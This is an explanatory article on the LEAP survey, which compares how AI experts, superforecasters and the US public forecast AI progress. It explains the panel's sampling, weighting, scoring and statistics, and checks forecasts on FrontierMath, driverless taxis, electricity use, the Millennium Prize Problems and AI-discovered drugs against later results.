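# How LEAP compares AI experts, superforecasters and the public on the same forecasts

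## The three groups and how their forecasts are compared

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey in which AI specialists, people with strong forecasting records and ordinary US adults make numerical forecasts about the future of artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to support its creation. Each round, or wave, usually has five or six questions on a theme such as AI in science. For each question, participants give a forecast and a short written explanation, which FRI calls a rationale.

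*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the results of the first three waves. By June 2026 the panel had reached its ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) covers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and all three groups were still taking part. In the eighth wave, FRI repeated a question from the first wave, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeating questions lets FRI track changes of mind within the same group of people, which a one-off survey cannot do.

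Earlier surveys of AI experts mostly drew on authors from machine learning conferences, and their questions often left room for interpretation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, attribute part of the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive to differing definitions. In one large expert survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people who seem to disagree by decades may have different events in mind, although Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.

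LEAP participants all see the same question, the same background text and past data, and the same resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for determining the correct answer. One question in the first wave was about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. Participants learned that the best score so far was 19%, that only the three easier tiers of problems would count, and that the research group Epoch AI would supply the result. If Epoch AI has no credible result, FRI will decide with input from at least three outside specialists. For questions that will have no public data, FRI intends to use the panel's own estimates of the true value on the resolution date.

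The precautions do not always work. FRI dropped a question about AI tools in school lessons from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. The background information shared with all participants can also be wrong. For a question on how many US work hours involve generative AI, participants saw a starting value of 2%, from an early draft of a study whose later version implies about 4%. Such an error probably harms the forecasts more than the comparison between groups, since everyone starts from the same wrong number. Murphy and colleagues also concede that shared information makes forecasts less independent, and independence helps make a crowd's average accurate.

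LEAP includes AI experts because they know the field, superforecasters because they have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics, and the public to measure what people outside the field expect. As questions resolve, comparing the groups' forecasts should show whether knowledge of AI or general forecasting skill helps more in predicting AI developments.

### Who takes part

| Group | Participants, Waves 1–3 | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
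|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | about $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | about $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The 339 experts each completed at least one of the first three surveys. They comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI sought people a policymaker would be likely to consult. For computer science, it invited the most-cited authors in AI and the lead authors of top-rated papers at two leading conferences. It found economists through citation rankings, a standing panel of prominent US economists, and conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, it invited contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it invited research staff at think tanks. FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential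 figures in AI and let invitees recommend others, which produced 172 more names.

FRI listed about 4,000 people it hoped to recruit across the four fields, not counting people who were recommended, and 280 of them (about 7%) completed a survey. Among industry staff, 57 out of 1,640 did (roughly 3.5%).

Superforecasters were far easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 FRI invited took part. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both routes rewarded accuracy on geopolitical questions, so LEAP is a test of whether that skill carries over to AI.

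To recruit the public sample, FRI first sent about 2,600 invitations on CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for research participants. It chose people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which had lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without education beyond high school, because too few people in these groups had responded. The participants are practised at taking surveys and are probably better at the task than a random sample of US adults would be.

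Based on the median time taken, experts earn about $227 an hour, superforecasters about $56 and the public about $17, before any prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. But superforecasters put in more effort than experts, taking twice as long for half the money, and 47% of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. All the times are probably underestimates, because the timer stops when a participant leaves the survey page, even to look something up. FRI removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public who had both rushed and written almost nothing. It also tested whether careless answers explain the public's forecasts and found no consistent evidence that they do.

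Individual waves have fewer respondents than these totals. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded.

### Weighting and its limits

Because so many experts declined, those who accepted might hold unusual views. FRI could compare some of their traits with those of the people it had first invited, and two differed notably. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement that aims to direct resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. FRI defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents.

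FRI corrects for such gaps by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts how much each person's answers count so that the sample matches a target on one trait, then moves to the next trait, and repeats the cycle until the sample roughly matches every target. Weighting on Effective Altruism alone would count each affiliated expert as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2 people. Weighting on lab employment alone would count each lab employee as 2.25 people. FRI also balances age, experience, gender, continent and education, and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. After weighting, 12% of the first-wave sample had ties to Effective Altruism and 16% worked at top labs. FRI weights the public to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party. It does not weight the superforecasters.

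Weighting the forecasts has little effect on the results. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians on every question and expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the forecasts are spread. For experts, the typical difference was zero in each of the three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the headline numbers do not depend on the over-representation of Effective Altruists.

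The expert sample is weaker evidence about the labs, because fewer than thirty respondents represent all the lab employees whom FRI invited. Giving their answers more than double weight doesn't help if the employees who declined think differently. The public sample has a similar problem. Weighting can give older Republicans their proper share, but those who do forecasting studies in their spare time may think differently from those who don't.

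### Questions and scoring

LEAP uses two main kinds of question. In the first, participants give the probability of an event, such as AI solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by 2030. In the second, they forecast an uncertain number, such as the best FrontierMath score, by giving quantiles, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who enters 40%, 60% and 80% believes the score has a one-in-four chance of falling below 40%, an even chance of falling below 60%, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding 80%. For a few questions, participants give a single best estimate, such as the share of LEAP experts who will agree with some statement in 2030.

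FRI scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The rule discourages exaggeration because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by reporting 90%.

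Quantile forecasts need a different rule, the quantile or pinball loss, which charges unequally for guessing too high and too low. At the 25th percentile, each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 0.25, and each point by which it falls short costs 0.75. At the 75th percentile the charges are the other way round, and at the median both are 0.5. Take a forecaster who enters 10, 20 and 40 for a share that turns out to be 30%. The losses are:

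- 25th percentile: 0.25 × (30 − 10) = 5
- Median: 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5
- 75th percentile: 0.25 × (40 − 30) = 2.5

The total is 12.5, and again lower is better. The unequal penalties give forecasters a reason to report their true 25th percentile, the number they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

Both rules are proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. It does not necessarily give the best expected prize money. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a large prize for the top few can tempt forecasters into extreme answers, because a bold guess that turns out to be right scores higher than a sensible one. They had not yet published the full prize formula when the first results came out.

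### Reading the comparisons

FRI mostly summarises each group by its median forecast. If five experts give central estimates of 5%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 70%, the median is 18%, and it stays at 18% if the highest estimate rises to 90%. "The median expert" may therefore be a different person on every question. FRI also takes the median of each group's 25th percentile forecasts and the median of its 75th percentile forecasts. On two questions about broad scenarios, where participants divide 100% among several options, it reports averages instead so that the totals add up to 100%.

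A median doesn't show the spread of forecasts, which arises both because people disagree with one another and because each is unsure of their own answer. To separate these two sources, FRI fits a curve to each person's quantiles, combines the curves and splits the total variance. Personal uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance among experts and 37% among the public, and disagreement accounts for the rest. The method involves some guesswork about the tails, since participants give no numbers below the 25th percentile or above the 75th.

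FRI uses the Mann-Whitney test to judge whether two groups really differ. The test ranks both groups' forecasts together, from lowest to highest, and checks whether one group's forecasts rank higher than chance would explain. FRI calls a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time between groups with no real difference.

FRI measures the size of a difference separately, using Cliff's delta. To compare experts with the public, it pairs every expert's forecast with every public participant's forecast. Delta is the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which the public participant's is higher. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that neither group's forecasts tend to be higher.

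Across the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress, the delta between experts and the public is 0.16. If there are no ties, the expert forecasts more progress in 58 of every 100 pairs and the member of the public in 42, a difference of 16 percentage points. Murphy and colleagues describe this as the expert being "16% more likely" to predict faster progress "than would be expected by random chance". This is accurate, because 58 is 16% more than the 50 expected from a coin toss, but it is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that experts come out ahead 16% more often than the public (58 is 38% more than 42) or that their forecasts are 16% higher. Delta depends only on which forecast in each pair is higher, not on the size of the gap. When there are ties, different shares can give the same delta. For example, 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 ties for the expert also give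 0.16.

FRI ran these tests on unweighted data, so experts with ties to Effective Altruism still count at their full 28%. The medians printed beside the tests are weighted. FRI plans to add weights to the tests in later work.

Group size also affects whether a difference is statistically significant. With more than a thousand members of the public, even a slight difference from the experts can be significant. In the low-end (25th percentile) forecasts for self-driving taxi trips in 2027, a delta of just 0.085 between experts and the public is significant. With only 60 superforecasters, a larger difference can fall short of significance. For the share of new-drug sales in 2027 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the delta between experts and superforecasters is 0.14, which is not significant. Experts and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts, compared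 with 9% for experts and the public, and group size probably explains some of that gap.

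## Benchmarks and adoption: where experts forecast more than the public

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts where it is clear whether a higher or lower answer means more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 48 of them (71%), more on 14 (21%) and about the same on 6 (9%). Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 47 (69%), predicted less progress on 18 (26%) and predicted more on 3 (4%).

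The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because each combination of date and percentile counts as a separate forecast. The question about driverless taxis accounts for six (three percentiles each for 2027 and 2030), and superforecasters are significantly below the experts on all six. These make up a third of the 18 forecasts on which superforecasters are lower than the experts. The three on which they are higher are all about drug sales in 2040. FRI left out questions with no clear direction, such as employment, since faster AI progress could go with either more jobs or fewer.

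### How group size affects the count

A rough calculation shows how much the small number of superforecasters affects these counts. Suppose that two groups of n and m people hold the same views and that no two forecasts tie. Cliff's delta will still differ from zero by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of these chance differences, is about

√((n + m + 1) / (3nm))

The formula follows from the standard variance of the Mann-Whitney statistic. If U is the number of pairs in which the first group's forecast is higher, U has a variance of nm(n + m + 1)/12, and delta equals 2U/(nm) − 1. A gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Wave 2 of LEAP had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, which gives these thresholds:

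- Experts and superforecasters: the standard error is √(336 / 48,198) ≈ 0.083, so delta must exceed about 0.16.
- Experts and the public: the standard error is √(1,300 / 849,282) ≈ 0.039, so delta must exceed about 0.08.

Real forecasts include ties because people like round numbers, but the approximation is close. For the delta of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters on drug sales in 2027, it gives a p-value of about 0.09, compared with the published value of 0.084.

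Across all 68 forecasts, the average delta is 0.098 between experts and superforecasters and 0.16 between experts and the public. A delta of 0.098 is not significant with 58 superforecasters but would be with a thousand. Superforecasters are closer to the experts than the public is, but by less than the contrast between 69% and 9% suggests.

The same caution applies to comparisons among the experts. FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues say this raises questions about the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and industry staff optimistic. But with Wave 2's 60 economists and 57 industry staff, a delta must exceed about 0.21 to be significant, so the test would usually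 miss a gap as large as the average one between experts and the public. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller groups give these comparisons less statistical power.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an evaluation in which an AI model works on each problem, can run Python code, and submits a short program that returns the answer. Of the problems that count for LEAP, a quarter are at the level of a strong undergraduate or a mathematical olympiad, half need a serious graduate-level background, and a quarter need a specialist in the field. Epoch AI gave 23 of these problems to teams of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, who had internet access and four and a half hours. The average team scored 19%, the same as the best AI score when LEAP participants made their forecasts, although the teams attempted only a small sample of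 the problems under a tight time limit.

The table below shows each group's median forecast of the best AI score. The ranges in brackets run from the group's median 25th percentile forecast to its median 75th percentile forecast.

| End of | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% (20–35%) |
| 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% (28–50%) |
| 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% (36–65%) |

Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The experts' and the public's forecasts differed by 4 percentage points for 2025 and by 25 points for 2030.

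The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Although the question had only months to run, the median expert was 9.7 points too low and the median member of the public 13.7 points too low. Superforecasters presumably missed by about as much as the experts. More than three-quarters of the experts gave a central estimate below the actual score, but the score was just inside the range that the median expert thought had an even chance of containing it. It was above the public's range. The experts also did better when the pinball loss is applied to each group's three median figures, with a penalty of about 9, compared with 16 for the public.

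A less select group had made a closer forecast. AI Digest, which runs an annual survey about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. As Epoch AI explains, people who answered before the announcement were far too low and those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled out. The 25% came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI's tests put o3 nearer 19%.

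AI scores have since passed the median forecasts for 2030 of both LEAP groups, 75% for experts and 50% for the public, about four and a half years early. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at about the same level. FRI treats a score of 90% as saturation, the point at which the test has little left to measure. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a central forecast that high for 2030. The three easier tiers are probably at or near saturation now, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, the harder set that LEAP's question excludes.

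These newer scores come from a corrected version of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 123 of the roughly 300 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5 more. Scores rose across the board, which suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong on the old version. If correct answers to every flawed problem had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57%, and the experts' 75% would have been impossible. The forecasts and the 87% are therefore not quite comparable. The flaws also mean that the 40.7% at the end of 2025 probably understated what AI could do. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so the result from Anthropic's Fable 5 is cleaner evidence of progress than OpenAI's results.

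The written rationales show how high and low forecasters reasoned, but not why experts as a group expected more than the public. One high forecaster noted that AI scores on MATH, an older benchmark, rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and thought FrontierMath scores of 70–80% or more were plausible by 2028. Others pointed out that reasoning models, which use more computation to work through a problem before answering, were still new and likely to improve. Low forecasters often believed that the fastest progress was already over. Some thought AI companies would lose interest in the benchmark, and one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Results so far support the higher forecasts.

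### Generative AI at work and in science

A benchmark score can jump when a company releases a new model, but adoption also depends on how quickly people and organisations change what they do. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10%. The delta is 0.29, well above the average for these two groups.

Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more, so the public's median is just above the bottom quarter of expert forecasts. Individual experts were unsure too. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be 9% or lower and a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 28%.

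The outdated starting figure of 2% makes the forecasts harder to interpret. FRI's revised figure, 4.1%, is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024. The median expert forecast a ninefold increase from 2%, and the median member of the public a fivefold one. With 4.1% as the starting point, the same forecasts are about 4.4 and 2.4 times the starting figure. If the true figure was at the top of the range, AI use at work had reached two-thirds of the public's forecast for 2030 before LEAP began.

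How much the error matters depends on how people made their forecasts. Given the revised figure, someone who expected use to grow ninefold would have forecast about 37%, and someone who expected fivefold growth about 20%. Someone who instead imagined a typical working day in 2030 might not have changed their answer. If the forecasts turn out to be too low, the error could be part of the reason for both groups.

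The public also expects slower adoption in science. In Wave 2, participants forecast what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, using the method of an earlier study that found about 3% in 2022. Experts predicted roughly 30%. The public predicted about 21%, which was also below the superforecasters' forecast. Many participants with low forecasts doubted the measure because it relies on abstracts. Researchers may stop mentioning AI there once it becomes as ordinary as using a computer, so a low figure in 2030 could reflect either little AI use or nearly universal use.

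### Driverless taxis

LEAP asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips will use vehicles with at least Level 4 automation. Level 4 vehicles need no human intervention while the system is driving, but may work only in certain places or conditions. Superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts of the three groups. The ranges in brackets again run from the median 25th percentile forecast to the median 75th.

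| Group | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% (2.3–15%) | 20% (8–35%) |
| Public | 5% (2–8.6%) | 12% (5–20%) |
| Superforecasters | 2% (1–4.2%) | 8% (4–20%) |

These gaps are large. Between experts and superforecasters, delta is 0.45 for the 2027 medians and 0.37 for the 2030 medians, far above the threshold for significance with a group of about 60. Between experts and the public, delta is 0.16 for 2027 and 0.26 for 2030.

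No official body was publishing the share when FRI wrote the question, so FRI estimated it at 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. If the share doubled every year, it would reach about 2.2% at the end of 2027 and 17.3% at the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median for 2027 is close to that 2027 figure. The experts' 7% would require the share to nearly triple each year.

After 2027, the superforecasters' medians imply faster growth than the experts'. They rise fourfold, from 2% in 2027 to 8% in 2030, while the experts' medians rise a little less than threefold. The groups therefore disagree mainly about how quickly driverless taxis will spread by 2027, and the superforecasters' 2030 figure is lower because their 2027 figure is lower. This reading is rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each year.

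Experts with high forecasts often pointed to Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis. They argued that its service was more than doubling each year, that its cars had fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that more trips would produce more data, which would make the cars safer. One participant projected Waymo's fleet size and arrived at 1.4% of all rides in January 2028 and 18% in 2031, then raised the estimate because Tesla, with its existing factories, might deploy five times as many cars. The 1.4% figure is below even the superforecasters' median for 2027, so a forecast of 7% for that year seems to require either much faster growth at Waymo or a large contribution from another company.

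Those who gave low forecasts had heard such predictions before, and one noted that driverless cars had always seemed closer than they were. Some argued that companies must adapt the technology to each city, even to individual intersections, so success in Phoenix is weak evidence that they will succeed in New York. Snow and ice are another obstacle, since the early services were in cities with little of either. Others cited fares 30–40% above those of Uber and Lyft, differing state rules and opposition from drivers.

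In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, forecasts 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, the figures that annual doubling produces. Asked why his 2027 forecast was so far below the experts' median, Mayland speculated that he gave more weight to regulation and physical barriers, while the experts expected driverless taxis to spread in step with progress in AI.

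This is one person's guess, and it fits 2027 better than 2030. Mayland's forecast for 2030 is close to the experts' median and more than twice the superforecasters'. He also warned that an accident could cause a regulatory backlash, and that a single year without growth would greatly change the result. Annual doubling with one flat year would give about 8.6% in 2030, close to the superforecasters' median.

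The 2027 forecasts will resolve first, but the outcome may be hard to measure. Mayland noted that FRI's estimate for 2024 covers only Waymo, which is fairly open about its data. Tesla, Uber and Lyft may be less open, and an incomplete count would favour the groups with lower forecasts.

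## Electricity, mathematics and drugs: where the usual order weakens or reverses

Wave 2 of LEAP, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, was mainly about AI in science. Three of its questions do not fit the pattern of experts expecting more than the public. They cover AI's use of electricity, the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and sales of drugs discovered with AI. On electricity and mathematics, experts and the public gave similar forecasts, according to LEAP's report on the wave. On drugs, the public gave a higher forecast than experts for 2027 but a lower one for 2040, and superforecasters gave by far the highest forecast for 2040.

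### How similar the experts and the public are

Murphy and colleagues also call experts and the public similar on electricity and the Millennium Prize, but they do not print the public's medians or the test results for either question. From their totals, the two groups must have differed significantly on at least 8 of the 12 forecasts for these questions (three percentiles at three dates for electricity, and one probability at three dates for the prize). Across all 68 forecasts, the groups were statistically indistinguishable on only 6, and 2 of those are about drug sales in 2030, which leaves at most 4 for electricity and the prize.

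The public was significantly above the experts on 14 forecasts, 4 of them about drugs. Some or all of the other 10 could be about electricity and mathematics, but these totals are not enough to show that the public expects more than experts on those topics. The gaps may also be small, since a Cliff's delta of 0.08 is enough for significance here and two groups can differ by that much while having the same median.

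A question about AI's weaknesses is probably another of the 14. Participants predicted what share of LEAP's experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven limitations is still serious. The experts' median forecast was 55% for metacognition, which includes noticing and correcting one's own errors, and 50% for both robotics and handling unfamiliar tasks. The public's medians were between 25% and 35% for all seven. FRI treats fewer limitations as more progress, so the public looks more optimistic. But such similar answers suggest that many members of the public didn't have a separate view of each limitation.

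### Electricity

FRI wanted forecasts of the share of US electricity used to train and run AI. It is hard to know what a given server is doing, so the question counts all electricity used by servers specialised for AI. FRI put this share at 1% in 2024. The brackets again show the median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts.

| Year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% (2–7%) | 3% (1.5–4.5%) |
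| 2030 | 7% (4.5–12%) | 6% (3–8%) |
| 2040 | 12% (6–20%) | 10% (5–15%) |

For comparison, Texas uses close to 12% of US electricity. The experts' medians imply that AI's share will grow by about 59% a year until 2027, 21% a year from 2027 to 2030, and less than 6% a year in the 2030s. Many people with high forecasts pointed to the data centres that technology companies had already promised to build. People with low forecasts expected delays from permits, chip supply and transmission lines, and some thought investors would stop funding companies that lose money on AI.

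Participants also saw several published projections. Epoch AI projected that AI's share would be around 10% by 2030. Another projection put the share of all US data centres, including those that do not run AI, at 4.6–9.1% in 2030. Many forecasters started from figures like these, which may be why the groups are closer together on electricity than on driverless taxis, where participants had an estimate of the current share but no forecasts.

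The most recent estimate for AI alone is consistent with FRI's starting figure. S&P Global reported that in August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated that AI in the US needed about 5 gigawatts of power and could need more than 50 by 2030. Total US consumption in 2025 was 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026), or about 479 gigawatts on average. Five gigawatts running constantly would be about 1% of that. Based on the official projection of total consumption in 2027, the experts' 4% would mean an average of 20 gigawatts for AI, and the superforecasters' 3% about 15.

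Newer estimates show that all data centres together now use about 4.5% of US electricity and could use 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5–15% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). If the experts are right about 2027, AI servers alone will use nearly as large a share that year as all data centres do now. The experts' 7% forecast for 2030 is about 60% of the share projected for all data centres, and the superforecasters' 6% is about half.

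Projections of data centers' electricity use have risen since participants made their forecasts. In *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (2026), Marshall reported that the Electric Power Research Institute's estimates were about 60% higher than two years earlier. Forecasters who relied on the older projections may have made forecasts that were too low. The new projections are also uncertain, largely because of AI. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours for 2030. Assuming that AI servers run harder and draw more power when idle is enough to bring the estimate to 782.

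FRI counts a higher share of electricity use as more AI progress, but inefficient computing also raises that share. If AI companies do 20 times as much computing as before and each computation needs a fifth as much electricity, consumption rises fourfold. If efficiency doesn't improve at all, consumption rises twentyfold, so the world with less technical progress has the higher figure. Some forecasters who gave high figures replied that efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it, in which case efficiency gains would save little electricity.

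The share also depends on factors that have little to do with AI's abilities. Companies could build their data centres abroad, and electric cars could lower AI's share by raising total US consumption. One forecaster gave a high figure for a pessimistic reason, expecting weak regulation and a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries to cause an explosion in energy use. So even if the public's electricity forecasts turn out to be higher than the experts', they would be poor evidence that the public expects more from AI. The usual order returned on a related Wave 4 question about the worldwide capacity of very large data centres in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports medians of 92 gigawatts for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public.

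### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more.

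The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the historical record alone would suggest. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t). Counting from September 2025, this gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. A rate based on one event is very rough, and it includes solutions found without AI. Even so, the median expert seems to have expected AI to make little difference to the pace before 2030.

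Many low forecasters cited this record and also argued that the problems need new concepts, whereas AI could only recombine known techniques. They considered AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad weak evidence, because gifted school students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

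Forecasters who gave high estimates most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and would do so within about a year and a half. Others noted that mathematicians can check a proof with certainty, which helps in training AI, and that AI could work alongside proof-checking software.

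The forecasters who gave high forecasts were right about the problem, Navier-Stokes, but expected a company other than OpenAI to solve it. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can "blow up", with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution in which a vortex spirals inward, stretches and blows up. A group of AI agents found the proof, and OpenAI checked it with the proof-checking language Lean, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

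Credit for the Navier-Stokes result is in dispute. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had proved a blowup for the Euler equations, a related result that many see as a step towards Navier-Stokes. The dispute is unlikely to affect the LEAP question, which is about whether AI contributed, not who came first.

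The question resolves yes only if, by the deadline, the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. A correct proof does not count if the institute has made no such report by the deadline.

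Some forecasters who gave low probabilities thought these rules made a yes resolution almost impossible before 2030, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. For OpenAI's proof, that wait would end in September 2028 at the earliest, after the 2027 deadline but before the 2030 one. However, the rules require a report that someone has found a solution rather than an award, so an earlier statement by the institute could be enough. It is unclear whether the institute has made such a statement or whether FRI has resolved the question.

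If the answer is yes for 2027, it will be yes for the later dates too. The median expert's Brier scores would then be (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. We would need the other groups' medians to calculate their exact scores, but forecasts close to the experts' would score about the same. For 2027, a group at 5% would score 0.90 and a group at 15% would score 0.72. Scores would vary more within the expert group. The 25th percentile forecast, 3%, would score 0.94, and the 90th percentile forecast, 44.5%, would score 0.31.

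But if the Clay Institute is slow, the 2027 question could resolve no, and the median expert's 10% would score a nearly perfect 0.01. That score would overstate how well experts had foreseen AI's mathematical ability. A solution within a year of the survey is some evidence that the forecast was too low, but not proof that it was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

### AI-discovered drugs

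For drugs, participants forecast the share of sales revenue that comes from AI-discovered drugs. The question covers drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in the resolution year or the year before, so the 2027 figure will include drugs approved from January 2026 onwards. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its developers made significant use of AI in ways that would probably not have been possible before 2023. FRI put the starting share at 0%.

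| Year | Experts | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% | Not significantly different from experts |
| 2030 | 5% | Not significantly different from experts | Not significantly different from experts |
| 2040 | 25% | 15% | 45% |

The public's forecast for 2027 is higher than the experts', and the difference is statistically clear but small in practice. The agency approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. If it approves about 105 over 2026 and 2027 and AI-discovered drugs sell as well as others, the experts' 1.6% would be fewer than two drugs and the public's 2.5% fewer than three. The gap is widest at the low end. Delta for 2027 is −0.26 at the 25th percentile, −0.19 at the median and −0.09 at the 75th percentile, where a negative value means that the public's forecast is usually higher. The median expert's 25th percentile was 0%, so experts saw a real chance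 that no AI-discovered drug would be on sale.

There is good reason to expect a slow start, because drugs that succeed take an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of 2023 would reach the market in 2033. All participants saw the figures for trial lengths, so unequal access to them cannot explain the public's higher forecast, though experts may have given them more weight.

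By 2040 the order reverses and the experts' median is higher than the public's, with a delta of 0.28 between them. The gap is wider at the high end of the forecasts. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 43%, while the median member of the public gave the same chance that it would exceed 23%. Between 2027 and 2040, the experts' medians rise about sixteenfold and the public's sixfold. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to arrive a little sooner than the experts did, but to spread much more slowly.

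Superforecasters' 45% forecast for 2040 is surprising because they gave lower forecasts than experts for driverless taxis and electricity. At the average pace, drugs approved in 2039 and 2040 will have entered trials between about 2028 and 2030. The forecast therefore implies that AI will be important in drug discovery by the end of this decade, unless trials become much faster.

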